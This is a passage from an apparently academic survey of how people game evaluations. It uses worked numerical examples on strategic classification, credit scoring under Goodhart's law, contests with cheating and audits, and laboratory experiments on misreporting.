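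Now suppose the school and the employers overrate her ability by a tenth of a standard deviation. Her results are worse than they expected, so they conclude that studying does little for her. The school assesses her less carefully, she studies less, and her results again fall short of their expectations. *h* and her studying settle at about 0.44. If they overrate her by a fifth of a standard deviation, assessment keeps falling until their estimate of how much studying helps her reaches the lowest value they considered possible.

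Underrating her by a tenth instead raises *h* and her studying to about 0.54. Echenique and Li apply this to the stereotype that girls have less raw talent for science. A school that believes this will attribute a girl's good results to diligence and assess her more closely, and she will study harder than an equally able boy. If employers pay only for perceived ability, she will still earn less than he will.

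## The case for changing the scoring rule

An evaluator usually can't stop agents from responding to her rule, but she can choose the rule with their response in mind. The simplest change is often to raise the pass mark. In the strategic classification game of Hardt and colleagues, Jury publishes a rule, and Contestant can then change his features at some loss to his payoff. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with scores from 1 to 100, where only people with a true score of at least 50 are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's payoff, and each extra point subtracts 1/3.

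If the pass mark is 50, people with true scores of 48 and 49 buy the points they need and pass. If it is 52, someone with a 49 would have to spend 1 to get a pass worth 1, so he doesn't bother, while people with a 50 or 51 buy the points they need. Jury then accepts exactly the qualified people, but some of them have to buy points they wouldn't need if nobody gamed, an expense Braverman and Garg call the cost of strategy.

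### When a rule can make effort the best reply

A higher pass mark can keep unqualified people out, but in this game nobody becomes better qualified. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) cites Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2020) among the researchers who have looked for rules that encourage effort instead of gaming. The basic obstacle is that the evaluator can reward only what she sees. If gaming produces the same features as effort more easily, agents will game under any rule based on those features.

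She can sometimes avoid this by combining several measures. Suppose an hour of teaching raises a class's test score by 2 points and its essay mark by 2. An hour of drilling past papers raises only the test score, by 3, and an hour spent rewriting the pupils' essays raises only the essay mark, by 3. If only the test counts, the teacher drills. If the two marks are averaged, an hour of teaching earns the teacher 2 points and an hour of either shortcut earns 1.5, so the teacher teaches. The same is true for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds, with the rest on the essay.

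If an hour of teaching raises each mark by only 1.4, no weighting of the two marks will make teaching the teacher's best choice. She can raise both marks by 1.5 by splitting the hour between the two shortcuts, so she scores higher that way under any rule that rewards higher marks. The evaluator then needs a new measure or a way to catch the shortcuts.

### Improving, gaming or giving up

Detection helps because gaming no longer guarantees a pass. Suppose an agent is *d* points below a pass mark, and passing is worth 6 units of effort to him. Improving takes 2 units of effort per point and always works. Gaming takes 1 unit per point, but the evaluator detects it one time in three and strikes out the result. Improving is therefore worth 6 − 2*d*, and gaming is worth ⅔ × 6 − *d* = 4 − *d* on average. The agent improves if *d* is at most 2, games if it is between 2 and 4, and does nothing if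 it is above 4.

The agents closest to the pass mark improve because improving takes little more effort than gaming and carries no risk. For those further away, gaming saves enough effort to outweigh the risk. The table shows how the boundaries move with the chance of detection and the gain from passing, which is the reward gap here.

| Gain from passing | Chance of detection | Improve if *d* is | Game if *d* is |
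|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | up to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| 9 | 1/3 | up to 3 | 3 to 6 |
| 6 | 1/6 | up to 1 | 1 to 5 |
| 6 | 1/2 | up to 3 | never |

A larger reward gap leads more people to improve and more to game, in the same proportion. Better detection moves people from gaming to improvement. Once the evaluator catches half of all gaming, nobody games, and catching more has no further effect. This threshold depends only on the two costs. If gaming cost 0.5 per unit, she would have to catch three quarters of it. She could also fine the people she catches. If she catches a third of gaming, a fine of 3 lowers its value to 3 − *d*, which eliminates it.

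Raising the pass mark by one unit would move the score ranges in which people improve or game up by one unit. Some people who used to pass without doing anything would start to improve, some improvers would turn to gaming, and the weakest gamers would give up. Whether more people improve therefore depends on how many have scores in each range.

### Who games when results are uncertain

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, manipulation and improvement each have a fixed cost and raise an agent's score by a random amount, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Improvement costs more, tends to raise the score further, and makes the agent qualified. The paper finds three patterns of behaviour, which a small example can reproduce. Suppose acceptance is worth 1. Manipulation costs 0.2 and adds between 0 and 10 points, with every amount equally likely. Improvement adds between 5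 and 10.

| Cost of improvement | Manipulate if short by | Improve if short by | Do nothing if short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | less than 1 | 1 to 8.5 | more than 8.5 |
| 0.6 | less than 4, or 6 to 8 | 4 to 6 | more than 8 |
| 0.8 | less than 8 | never | more than 8 |

In every row, the agents just below the pass mark manipulate, whereas in the previous example they improved. There, an agent who was slightly short could improve slightly with almost no effort, like a pupil who needs to learn one more fact. Here, he must make the full effort to improve however small his shortfall, like a job applicant who would need another degree. He therefore prefers to try manipulation, which takes little effort and will probably succeed.

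The paper then compares a firm that expects these responses with one that doesn't. Under fairly restrictive assumptions about how scores are distributed, the firm that expects them sets a higher pass mark. Unqualified agents then manipulate less, but qualified agents manipulate more. This suits the firm, which would otherwise reject some qualified agents with low scores. The hard-working teachers who corrected their bad luck were a similar case. If improvement is easy enough, both groups also improve more, although the firm was only trying to accept the right people. But if the firm lowers the pass mark for a disadvantaged group to equalise acceptance rates, that group may improve less.

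Shrivastava and colleagues treat gaming and improvement as a single action. In their model, a person's chance of being qualified depends on his features, and the same relationship holds after he changes them. Suppose a borrower with a credit score of 48 has a 48 percent chance of repaying and one with a score of 58 has a 58 percent chance. If people with a score of 48 raise it to 58, an extra 10 out of every 100 will repay, which is about 19 percent of the 52 who would have defaulted. The other 42 will still default despite their better scores.

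If borrowers are willing to raise their scores by up to 10 points, a bank that ignores this sets the pass mark at 50, where repaying becomes as likely as defaulting. A bank that assumes they are only gaming sets it at 60. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that, with a single feature, the best pass mark is from 50 to 60, because borrowers who raise their scores are more likely to repay than pure gamers. The upper limit depends on how the chance of repaying rises with the score. If it barely rose until 65 and then jumped, the bank would do better to draw people up to 65. They also find that the rule designed for pure gaming is a better substitute for the ideal rule than one that ignores people's responses.

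These results hold only if a raised score means as much as one that was high to begin with. That assumption may be reasonable for savings or coursework, but it is wrong for the parents who filled their attics with unread books.

### Giving less weight to what agents can distort

When there are several features, the evaluator can change how much each one counts. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) models an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, that combines a borrower's features into one score for a lender. Borrowers can distort each feature at a cost, for example by spreading their spending over several credit cards so that they seem to use less of their credit limit. Uneven distortion loses information, as uneven inflation did in the career-concerns model.

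Ball finds that the most accurate score usually underweights some features, to discourage distortion, and overweights others, to keep the score correct on average. Suppose borrowers' quality has a variance of 1, and each of two features equals quality plus noise with a variance of 1. Borrowers can distort only the first feature. Each borrower distorts that feature by its weight in the score times his distortion ability, which has a variance of 25 and is unrelated to his quality. The best weights depend on what the lender sees and what he can commit to.

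| | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Lender sees only the score | 0.173 | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| Lender sees both and commits to a rule | 0.170 | 0.415 | 0.394 |

A lender who saw both features could not keep to a weight of 0.173 unless he had committed to it. Borrowers would distort the first feature less, so he would want to rely on it more, until the weight was back at 0.2. A lender who sees only the score can't change the weight on one feature, because he doesn't know how much of the score came from each. But he can still rescale the whole score. If the company used the weights in the last row, he would notice that differences in quality were slightly larger than differences in the score and would scale the score up, which would give borrowers more reason to distort.

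Accuracy improves only slightly in this example, though borrowers also distort about 14 percent less. Ball aims to discourage unproductive distortion, but as in Frankel and Kartik's case, an evaluator who also wanted effort would have a reason to keep the weight higher.

### Estimates that are immune to Goodhart's law

Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, study a lender who has data on past borrowers from a time when they had no reason to manipulate it. In these data, a borrower's credit score is *a* + *bx*, where *x* is something like a financial ratio, and a higher score means a higher probability of repayment. If the lender publishes *a* and *b* and uses them to set interest rates, new borrowers inflate *x*. When she estimates the model again, at least one of *a* and *b* is lower, unless *b* was zero, in which case borrowers had nothing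 to gain from inflating *x*.

Gamba and Hennessy describe a model as immune to Goodhart's law if the lender would estimate the same model again from borrowers who had responded to it. The lender and the borrowers are then in a Nash equilibrium. In one version, each borrower can raise *x* by a fixed amount, at a cost that differs between borrowers. If *b* is large enough, there can be an equilibrium in which every borrower raises *x*.

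Suppose *a* is −2, *b* is 1, the fixed amount is 1, and these numbers support such an equilibrium. A borrower whose true *x* is 3 reports 4. The lender keeps *b* at 1 but lowers *a* to −3, so the borrower's score is −3 + 4 = 1, the same as he would get from an honest report under the original rule (−2 + 3). She predicts defaults as accurately as if manipulation were impossible, and she only has to estimate the model once more to find the right numbers.

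A lender who can commit to a model may want to bring this about. If *b* is low, her best slope is below *b*, which discourages manipulation. If *b* is high, her best slope is above *b*, which pushes the remaining honest borrowers to manipulate too, and she then lowers the intercept. Either slope makes inflation less uneven. This choice between slopes arises because manipulation comes in a fixed amount. If borrowers can choose how much to inflate and each extra unit costs them more than the last, commitment makes little difference in Gamba and Hennessy's numerical results.

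The lender in this model cares only about accuracy. In the equilibrium where everyone manipulates, all borrowers bear the burden of manipulating, but their scores end up where they would have been anyway. An evaluator who also cared about that burden, or about what else borrowers might have done with their time, would have a reason to prefer the flatter slope.

### Making the outcome less certain

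Another way to discourage gaming is to accept some people at random. In an example from Braverman and Garg, half of all people have a score of 1 and are unqualified, and half have a score of 2 and are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's payoff, and raising a score from 1 to 2 subtracts 0.5. If Jury accepts only people with a 2, everyone gets a 2. Any other nonrandom rule also accepts everyone or nobody, so Jury is right half the time. If she accepts everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1, the higher score adds only 0.5 to a person's chance of acceptance. Nobody gains by gaming, and she is right 75 percent of the time.

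Randomness can also help when a fixed rule would be perfectly accurate. In the earlier example, Jury made no mistakes with a pass mark of 52. But if there is one person at each score, those with a 50 and a 51 together spend 1 on extra points. If she instead accepts the person with a 49 with probability one third, the person with a 50 with probability two thirds, and everyone above that, each extra point adds at most a third to anyone's chances, so nobody buys any. She makes two thirds of a mistake on average, which is a smaller loss than the 1 spent under the fixed rule if a mistake counts as much as an acceptance is worth.

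Braverman and Garg prove a general version of this result. If Jury cares about accuracy minus the cost of strategy, one of her best rules gives nobody a reason to change his features, under basic assumptions about costs. Lauzier's contracts worked similarly, since pay never rose faster than the cost of faking a higher profit. But Braverman and Garg assume that changing a feature never makes anyone more qualified. If people could also raise their scores by improving, at the same cost or a higher one, the random rule would give them no reason to do that either.

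It is also hard to keep to a random rule. Once everyone has reported a true score, Jury would like to reject all the unqualified people, and if people expect that, they will game again. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one, she will be tempted to abandon it. The law may also forbid treating applicants with identical features differently. Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisier instead, for example by restricting what Jury may see, because it is easier for her to do without information than to ignore what she has seen. In some of their examples, this makes a fixed rule both more accurate and fairer to a minority whose costs of gaming are different.

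### When a more precise test backfires

In the one-teacher model, a test that separated good teaching from bad more sharply gave the teacher more reason to work. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, show how the same incentive can hurt an evaluator. An applicant knows his quality and can make an effort to look good, which is easier for better applicants. The evaluator sees a noisy measure of his effort, then approves or rejects him. Without evidence, she would reject everyone.

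With a more precise test, fewer idle applicants pass by chance and fewer hard-working ones fail by chance. But effort is also more likely to be rewarded, so more unqualified applicants make the effort. If the test was barely precise enough to be useful, these extra applicants are almost good enough, and the evaluator gains overall from the added precision. She loses if the test was already very precise, because there are few errors left to remove and the extra applicants are clearly unqualified.

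In one of Si and Zhou's examples, quality is spread evenly from 5 to 15, and approving an applicant is worth his quality minus 11 to the evaluator. Their formulas imply that, as the noise disappears, everyone with quality above about 7.8 makes the effort and passes. The evaluator then gets about 0.28 per applicant, compared with 0.8 if she approved only those above 11.

She could get the 0.8 by committing to a standard so high that only good applicants would try to meet it. Without a commitment, she would relax the standard after seeing the results, because anyone who just missed it would probably be a good applicant who had bad luck. Weaker applicants would expect this and try too.

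Precision always helps an evaluator who can commit to a standard. When two applicants compete for one place, Si and Zhou also find no pitfall as noise disappears, because the evaluator picks the one with the better result. The pitfall does not arise either in a version of the career-concerns model where the reward rises steadily with the result. A more precise test then leads everyone to put in slightly more effort, whereas under a pass-or-fail rule it leads some people to switch from no effort to a lot.

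The pitfall also depends on effort being wasted. If effort made applicants better, as studying often does, the evaluator might be glad that more of them tried. Someone who wants to encourage good work therefore has less reason to blur a test than someone who only wants to identify talent.

Committing to a stricter standard isn't always best. *Testing under Information Manipulation*, by Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, models a manager who commits to a standard for a test that both fit and unfit candidates can prepare for. If his main problem is unfit candidates who prepare, the standard should be stricter than the evidence alone would justify when most candidates are probably unfit, and more lenient when most are probably fit. Lowering an already low standard can discourage unfit candidates from preparing, because they are more likely to pass without preparation. If the response of fit candidates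 matters more, the advice is reversed.

### Results that are too good

Agents can also choose how noisy their results are. A fund manager with little skill can take large risks and hope to get lucky. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) shows that an investor may then do best to dismiss managers with very good results as well as those with bad ones.

Suppose good managers have an average result of 60 and bad ones 50, and the investor thinks a manager is equally likely to be either. She keeps him if his result makes him more likely to be good than bad. No manager can reduce the standard deviation of his results below 5. If all managers kept it at 5, she would keep every manager with a result above 55. But bad managers would then take more risk, since their average result is below the cut-off.

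In the equilibrium of this example, good managers keep their standard deviation at 5, and bad ones raise theirs to about 11. The investor keeps managers with results between about 53.5 and 71.6. A result of 75 is more likely to come from a bad manager who gambled than from a good one. With these cutoffs, gambling raises a bad manager's chance of staying from about 24 to 35 percent.

The investor doesn't always need an upper limit. A minimum is enough if she already thinks highly of a manager and no manager can reduce his risk very far, because even a bad manager then keeps his risk as low as he can. A minimum would also be enough if she could see how much risk managers took, because bad managers would copy the good ones. The model assumes that managers can't change a result once it has appeared. A manager who could secretly report a 75 as a 70 would easily get around the upper limit.

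Espinosa and Ray model managers who don't choose how hard to work, but they also describe a model by Hvide (2002) in which two competing agents choose both effort and risk. If the prize goes to the higher output, the agents take large risks and put in little effort. If it depends on how close each agent comes to a set target, they can end up working hard and taking little risk.

### Evaluators who gain from high marks

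A better rule is useful only if the evaluator wants to adopt it. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) argue that evaluators are self-interested too, and add society to the game as a third player. Society wants to know who has some quality, such as competence in a subject, but can't assess people itself, so it relies on an evaluator. The evaluator may have a different aim and design the test to serve it.

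Grade inflation is one example. A university that gives higher grades may get better teaching evaluations for its instructors and more donations from its former students. The students may feel better off as well. In a model with only a university and its students, it is hard to say what is wrong with this, since both seem to gain. But employers and others who rely on the grades learn less from them. The university does the evaluating itself, so it doesn't need to deceive an evaluator as the teacher who miscoded her pupils' answers did.

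Gaming a self-interested evaluator may even be good for society. Laufer and colleagues imagine a competent law graduate from a modest background who takes golf lessons before applying to an elite firm. The firm values golf because golfers tend to come from the same privileged background as its current lawyers. In a model with only the firm and the applicant, her lessons count as gaming. But society benefits when competent lawyers get these jobs, and the lessons help her get one.

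A university that benefits from high grades has little reason to raise its pass mark or commit to a strict standard. Society would have to impose such a rule, for example by limiting the share of top grades, but would still depend on the university to decide which students deserved them.

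## When competing agents reach a symmetric equilibrium and when they do not

A limit on the share of top grades makes students rivals, because the value of a good mark to one student then depends on how many others have one. Identical students under the same rules may all respond in the same way, or some may misreport while others stay honest. Which happens depends largely on whether one student's misreporting makes it more or less worthwhile for a rival to misreport.

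### Three teachers and one prize

Suppose the ministry replaces its bonus with a single prize of *W* = 15, again in hundreds of euros, for three identical teachers. It draws the winner at random from those with a good mark, or from all three if nobody has one. As before, *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.4 and *c* = 2, and miscoding a bad signal costs *k*. No teacher sees the others' signals or marks before she records her own mark.

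Let *g* be the probability that each rival has a good mark. A teacher with a good mark wins for certain if both rivals have bad marks, half the time if one of them has a good mark, and a third of the time if both do. With a bad mark she can win only if both rivals also have bad marks, and then only a third of the time. Her chances are therefore

good mark: (1 − *g*)² + *g*(1 − *g*) + *g*²/3

bad mark: (1 − *g*)²/3.

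The difference is (2 − *g*)/3, so the reward gap is

*R* = 15(2 − *g*)/3 = 10 − 5*g*.

A good mark is worth less to a teacher when her rivals have good marks more often. Suppose everyone works. If all three are honest, *g* is 0.8 and the gap is 6, so nobody gains by miscoding as long as *k* is at least 6. If all three miscode every bad signal, *g* is 1 and the gap is 5, so they keep miscoding as long as *k* is at most 5. When *k* is between 5 and 6, neither honesty by all three nor miscoding by all three is an equilibrium. At *k* = 5.5, a teacher with honest colleagues could gain 6 by spending 5.5 to miscode, but if her colleagues all miscoded, the same spending would gain her only 5.

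The only symmetric equilibrium is then mixed. Teachers randomise only if the gain from miscoding, 10 − 5*g*, equals its cost, 5.5, so *g* must be 0.9. Since 80 percent of signals are already good, teachers must miscode half of the other 20 percent. This equilibrium is fairly robust because if miscoding became more common, the gain would fall below 5.5 and some teachers would stop.

There are also asymmetric equilibria in pure strategies. When a teacher's two rivals behave differently, the average of their probabilities replaces *g*. Suppose one teacher miscodes every bad signal and the other two are honest. The miscoder faces two honest rivals, so a good mark is worth 6 to her and miscoding pays. Each honest teacher faces one honest rival and one who always has a good mark. The average is 0.9, so a good mark is worth exactly 5.5 to her and she gains nothing by changing. By the same reasoning,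 two teachers can miscode while the third is honest. At *k* = 5.7 only the first pattern is an equilibrium, and at *k* = 5.3 only the second. Identical teachers can therefore behave differently, so an inspector who catches one of the three miscoding cannot infer from that alone that she has a weaker conscience than her colleagues.

Agents can play a mixed equilibrium without deliberately randomising. Suppose the teachers' misreporting costs are spread evenly between 5.4 and 5.6, and each teacher knows only her own. If everyone with a cost below 5.5 miscodes, then half of all bad signals become good marks, *g* is 0.9, and a teacher whose cost is exactly 5.5 is indifferent. All three teachers follow the same rule, but their choices look random to an outsider who can't see their costs.

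Miscoding gains the teachers nothing as a group, because there is only one prize. In any symmetric equilibrium each teacher wins a third of the time, so her expected winnings are 5. If all are honest, she keeps 5 − 2 = 3. In the mixed equilibrium she also spends 5.5 on miscoding one year in ten, an average of 0.55 a year, so she keeps 2.45.

### When the teachers also choose their effort

A good signal is worth the smaller of *R* and *k*, as it was for a single teacher. In the mixed equilibrium both are 5.5, so working adds 0.4 × 5.5 = 2.2, more than the effort cost of *c* = 2. If *c* rises to 2.3, nobody works, because a good signal is never worth more than the 5.5 it costs to fake one, and so working can't add more than 2.2.

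Only 40 percent of signals are then good. With fewer genuine good marks in the draw, false ones become more valuable, and the teachers miscode more until *g* is back at 0.9. They now miscode five in six bad signals instead of one in two. The ministry sees 90 percent good marks before and after the change, but the share that are genuine has fallen from 89 to 44 percent. The evaluator who paid only for what she could infer had the same problem, but here competition between the teachers causes it.

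Rivals who miscode can also discourage a teacher who would never miscode herself. If her effort cost is 2.3 and her colleagues are honest and hard-working, working adds 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 to her expected reward, so she works. If her colleagues miscode and 90 percent of their marks are good, working adds only 2.2, so she does not work.

Even if everyone is honest, there may be no symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose *k* is so high that nobody miscodes. If all three teachers work, a good mark is worth 6 and working adds 2.4. If none of them works, a good mark is worth 8 and working adds 3.2. When *c* is between 2.4 and 3.2, each teacher would want to stop working if the others worked and to start if they didn't, so neither case is an equilibrium. At *c* = 2.8, there is a symmetric mixed equilibrium in which each teacher works half the time. Then 60 percent of marks are good, a good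 mark is worth 7, and working adds 2.8, which equals *c*.

This arrangement lasts only while *k* is at least 7. If *k* falls to 6.5, working can add no more than 0.4 × 6.5 = 2.6, and everyone stops working. The teachers then miscode half of their bad signals, and the share of good marks rises from 60 to 70 percent. A ministry that judged its schools by their marks would see an improvement even though everyone had stopped working.

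### Fewer rivals or more prizes

With only two teachers, each decides as if she were alone, because a good mark is worth *W*/2 to her whatever mark her rival has. It raises her chance of winning from one half to 1 if the rival has a bad mark, and from 0 to one half if the rival has a good one. Two start-ups competing for an investor did affect each other's reporting, but only because the investor trusted a report less if it came from a start-up that exaggerated, whereas the ministry treats all good marks alike.

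The number of prizes matters as well. Suppose the ministry offers the three teachers two prizes of 10 each, with good marks served first and any prize left over drawn among the bad ones. If neither rival has a good mark, a good mark raises a teacher's chance from two thirds to 1. If one rival has one, it raises her chance from one half to 1, and if both do, from 0 to two thirds. The gap is now

*R* = 10(1 + *g*)/3,

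which grows as rivals get more good marks. With one prize, rivals' false marks crowd the draw. With two, they mainly hurt whoever is left with a bad mark.

When everyone works, this gap is 6 if all are honest and about 6.7 if all miscode. So at *k* = 6.3, universal honesty and universal miscoding are both equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which *g* is 0.89, but it is fragile, because everyone would gain from miscoding if it became slightly more common and nobody would if it became slightly less common.

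Effort behaves the same way when there are two prizes. With honest marks, working adds 2.4 if the other two teachers work and about 1.9 if neither does. At *c* = 2, either all three work or none do, and in both cases no teacher wants to change.

### Why a contest needs luck

So far a mark has been either good or bad, but many contests rank people on a finer scale. The standard model of these contests comes from *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981). Lazear and Rosen suggested that a company president's salary may be a prize that motivates everyone below him, since a vice-president whose pay triples on promotion is unlikely to have become three times as skilled in a day.

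In their basic model, two identical workers each produce an output equal to effort plus luck. The higher output wins *W*₁ and the lower one gets *W*₂, however narrow the margin. In the symmetric equilibrium each has an even chance, and each works until

marginal cost of effort = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *d*,

where *d* measures how likely it is that a little extra effort decides the contest. Formally, *d* is the probability density, at zero, of the difference between the two workers' luck. Lazear and Rosen showed that if the workers don't mind risk, competing firms will choose prizes that produce the same efficient effort as paying for each unit of output.

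They added in a footnote that this equilibrium may not exist if there is too little luck. Suppose winning pays 4 more than losing and effort costs half its square. If luck adds or subtracts up to 2 points, with every amount equally likely, *d* is 0.25. Each worker supplies 1 unit of effort, which costs 0.5, for an even chance of 4. If luck adds or subtracts only up to half a point, *d* is 1 and the formula gives 4 units of effort, which cost 8, so either worker would do better not to try. Both doing nothing is not an equilibrium either, because a small effort would then be well worth making. No single level of effort is the best choice for each worker when both choose it, so a symmetric equilibrium has to be mixed.

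The opportunity to misreport makes this problem worse. Suppose luck is worth up to 1.2 points either way. With honest results, each worker supplies 1.67 units of effort at a cost of 1.39, which is less than the 2 he expects to win. Now suppose that, with the same prizes and luck, each worker can also inflate his result, at a separate cost of half the square of the amount he adds. The formula then gives 1.67 units of both effort and inflation, at a total cost of 2.78. Each worker would rather do nothing, so there is no longer a symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies. If luck is worth up to 2 points, the equilibrium still exists. Each worker then supplies 1 unit of effort and 1 of inflation, the two inflated amounts cancel out, and both workers are 0.5 worse off than in an honest contest.

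### Audits and forfeited prizes

In the single-agent models, *k* included the penalty for misreporting. In a contest, a cheat who is caught may also lose the prize, and the organiser then has to decide what to do with it. Curry and Mongrain (2009), in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, studied how organisers can use prizes to spend less on monitoring.

In a small example, two contestants compete for a prize of 10. A cheat always beats an honest rival, and two contestants who behave alike are equally likely to win. The organiser audits each contestant separately and catches a cheat 60 percent of the time. A cheat she catches cannot win the prize but pays no fine. The table gives a contestant's expected winnings.

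| | Rival is honest | Rival cheats, and nobody gets a forfeited prize | Rival cheats, and the runner-up gets a forfeited prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Cheat | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |

If the organiser keeps forfeited prizes, both contestants being honest is an equilibrium, and so is both cheating, because an honest contestant can't win against a cheat. If the organiser instead passes the prize on to an uncaught runner-up, honesty is the better choice whatever the rival does. An earlier version of *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* likewise reports that contests can have several equilibria because the return to cheating depends on who else cheats, and that giving first prize to the best honest performer reduces this problem and the monitoring needed.

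That version also recommends monitoring winners more than losers. In the example, the organiser could audit only the winner and pass on any forfeited prize without another audit. A contestant who faced a cheat would then expect 6 from honesty and 5 from cheating, so honesty would still be best with half as many audits. This depends on the audits never mistaking an honest winner for a cheat.

In Gilpatric (2011), *Cheating in contests*, two identical players choose both effort and cheating. Wu and Bayer (2025), *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, report that the paper compares auditing players separately with auditing everyone or no one, and finds that auditing everyone or no one deters more cheating. The example suggests one reason. Suppose the organiser audits each contestant with a probability of only 40 percent, and the runner-up gets a forfeited prize.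 Against an honest rival, cheating earns 6 and honesty earns 5. Against a cheat, with separate audits, cheating earns 4.2 and honesty earns 4, so both contestants cheat. Part of the 4.2 comes from cases where the organiser catches the winner but not the runner-up. These cases never arise if the organiser audits both or neither. Cheating against a cheat then earns only 3, and in the symmetric equilibrium each contestant cheats half the time.

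Contestants often start from unequal positions. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* finds that the leader has more reason to cheat when audits are unlikely, and the trailing contestant has more reason when audits are likely. An organiser who wants to stop all cheating can therefore save money by auditing contestants according to their starting position or final rank.

The effect of the number of contestants is less clear. *Don't hate the player, hate the game* (Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin, 2016) cites Gilpatric's model and Ryvkin's 2013 model of doping for the claim that cheating becomes more common as contests grow. But Wu and Bayer report that in Ryvkin's model the enforcement needed to prevent doping doesn't always rise with the number of players. In the ministry's draw, adding teachers can make honesty harder or easier to sustain, depending on whether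 the prize grows with the group. Suppose everyone works and is honest. If the single prize is 5 per teacher, a good mark is worth 5 with two teachers, 6 with three and 6.2 with four, so honesty requires a higher *k* in larger groups. If the prize stays at 15, a good mark is worth 7.5, 6 and 4.65, so honesty becomes easier to sustain.

### Allowing a little misconduct

Gilpatric and Reiser (2017), in *Why Zero Tolerance of Misconduct Is Undesirable in Contests*, modelled a contest between two identical players who each choose how much misconduct to commit. They found that permitting some misconduct can lead to less of it than a limit of zero.

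Suppose each unit of inflation adds 1 to a player's expected winnings, whatever his rival does, and inflation costs half its square. Anyone above the limit faces an expected fine of 0.1. If the limit is zero, a player who inflates by 1 unit gains 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so both players do it. If the limit is 0.6, a player who stops there gains 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42, slightly more than the 0.4 from inflating fully, so both stop at 0.6. The same fine is now enough to deter them because they give up less by obeying the limit.

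The same limit increases misconduct when there is less to gain from inflating. If each unit of inflation adds only 0.4, a player could gain at most 0.08 before the fine, so a limit of zero keeps everyone honest. With a limit of 0.6, both players inflate by 0.4. Gilpatric and Reiser found that tolerance reduces misconduct when the temptation is strong and increases it when the temptation is weak, so organisers who don't know how strong it is face a trade-off.

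In the example, players either all break a given limit or all keep it, because the gain from inflation doesn't depend on what the rival does. In Gilpatric and Reiser's contest the gain does depend on the rival, and for a range of limits there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each player exceeds the limit only some of the time. An organiser who finds occasional violations under such a limit can't assume she has set it badly.

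### When contestants know their own ability

*Performance Manipulation* shows that a contest with any number of players can have a symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies. The players are identical until each privately learns his ability. They then all follow the same rule linking ability to behaviour, as the teachers with slightly different misreporting costs do, and abler players aim for results at least as good as those of less able ones. Luck again affects results, because each player controls only his average result.

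Contestants can improve their results with creative effort, which works better for abler people, or with mechanical effort, which works equally well for everyone. Mechanical effort is wasteful from the organiser's point of view, but it isn't misreporting. Larger gaps between successive prizes reduce the number of contestants who use only mechanical effort, because each further hour of it achieves less than the last, and anyone who wants a much better result eventually has to try something creative. A larger bonus had no such effect on the teacher who was sure she could miscode.

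The paper finds that if artificial intelligence makes mechanical effort productive enough, even the most able players rely on it entirely. They all aim for the same average result, so the ranking reflects only luck.

The paper also presents evidence from 28 machine learning contests held between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. A language model sorted the techniques in code from about 1,500 contestants into creative and mechanical ones. Contestants the site rated as experts used more creative techniques than the others (50 percent more in one passage, about twice as many in another) but a similar number of mechanical ones. This supports the assumption that creative effort suits more able people. It doesn't show that competition leads weaker contestants to do more mechanical work, because the data include no one who worked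 on the same problems outside a contest. Only about 3 percent of the entries came with public code, and contestants who share their code may not be typical.

### Lying about sums for a prize

Laboratory experiments can compare what people did with what they reported. Dutcher and colleagues gave 196 university students five minutes to add sets of five two-digit numbers. The students then marked their own answers and typed in how many they had got right, earning €0.30 for each correct answer they reported. They learned only after the first round that they would mark themselves, so that round measured their ability. The experimenters swapped the students' pens after each round so that nobody could change an answer unnoticed. They compared the worksheets with the reports only after everyone had been paid and left.

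In the second round, 50 students worked for the same €0.30 per answer. Another 50 entered a contest in pairs, in which the student who reported more correct answers earned €0.50 for each and the other earned €0.10 for each. Students in the contest exaggerated by 5.0 answers on average, compared with 0.7 for those on the fixed rate. Almost all the difference came from students who thought they were worse than average at the task. These students, only about two dozen people, solved 15.8 problems on average and claimed 9.6 more, while those who thought they were better than average exaggerated by 0.9.

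The contest had little effect on real work. Students in the contest solved 1.4 more problems than in the first round, and those on the fixed rate solved 1.3 more. Being able to lie did not noticeably reduce effort, but the test was weak because students spent only five minutes in a laboratory and had nothing else to do. A teacher who expects to inflate her results could spend her evenings on something other than her lessons for a whole year.

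Students in the contest also exaggerated more if they thought others did. They added nearly one false answer for each extra one they expected others to add, but this link was much weaker among students paid a fixed rate. In the draw with one prize, false marks were less worthwhile when rivals had more of them, because no mark is higher than a good one. In the contest, a student could outdo a rival's exaggeration with a larger one, up to the 40 problems on the sheet. But the experimenters asked about these beliefs at the end and didn't pay for accuracy, so some students may have overstated others' lies to excuse their own. Dutcher and colleagues doubt this, because low-ability students in the contest said that others had lied less than they had.

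The remaining 96 students could choose between the contest and the fixed rate, and about 40 percent chose the contest. Those who had lied in the first round were no more likely to choose it, and those who chose it were no better at sums than those who didn't. Good students who stayed out expected contestants to exaggerate by 4.5 answers on average, whereas weak students who entered expected 0.8. If people expect contestants to lie, a contest may therefore fail to attract talented people, even if it doesn't attract more liars.

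An experiment by Faravelli and colleagues (2015) reached different conclusions. They found little difference in lying between a contest and a fixed rate, and people inclined to lie did prefer the contest. Half the puzzles in that experiment were impossible to solve, and Dutcher and colleagues suggest that frustrated participants may have felt entitled to lie under either scheme.

### Making managers pay part of the fine

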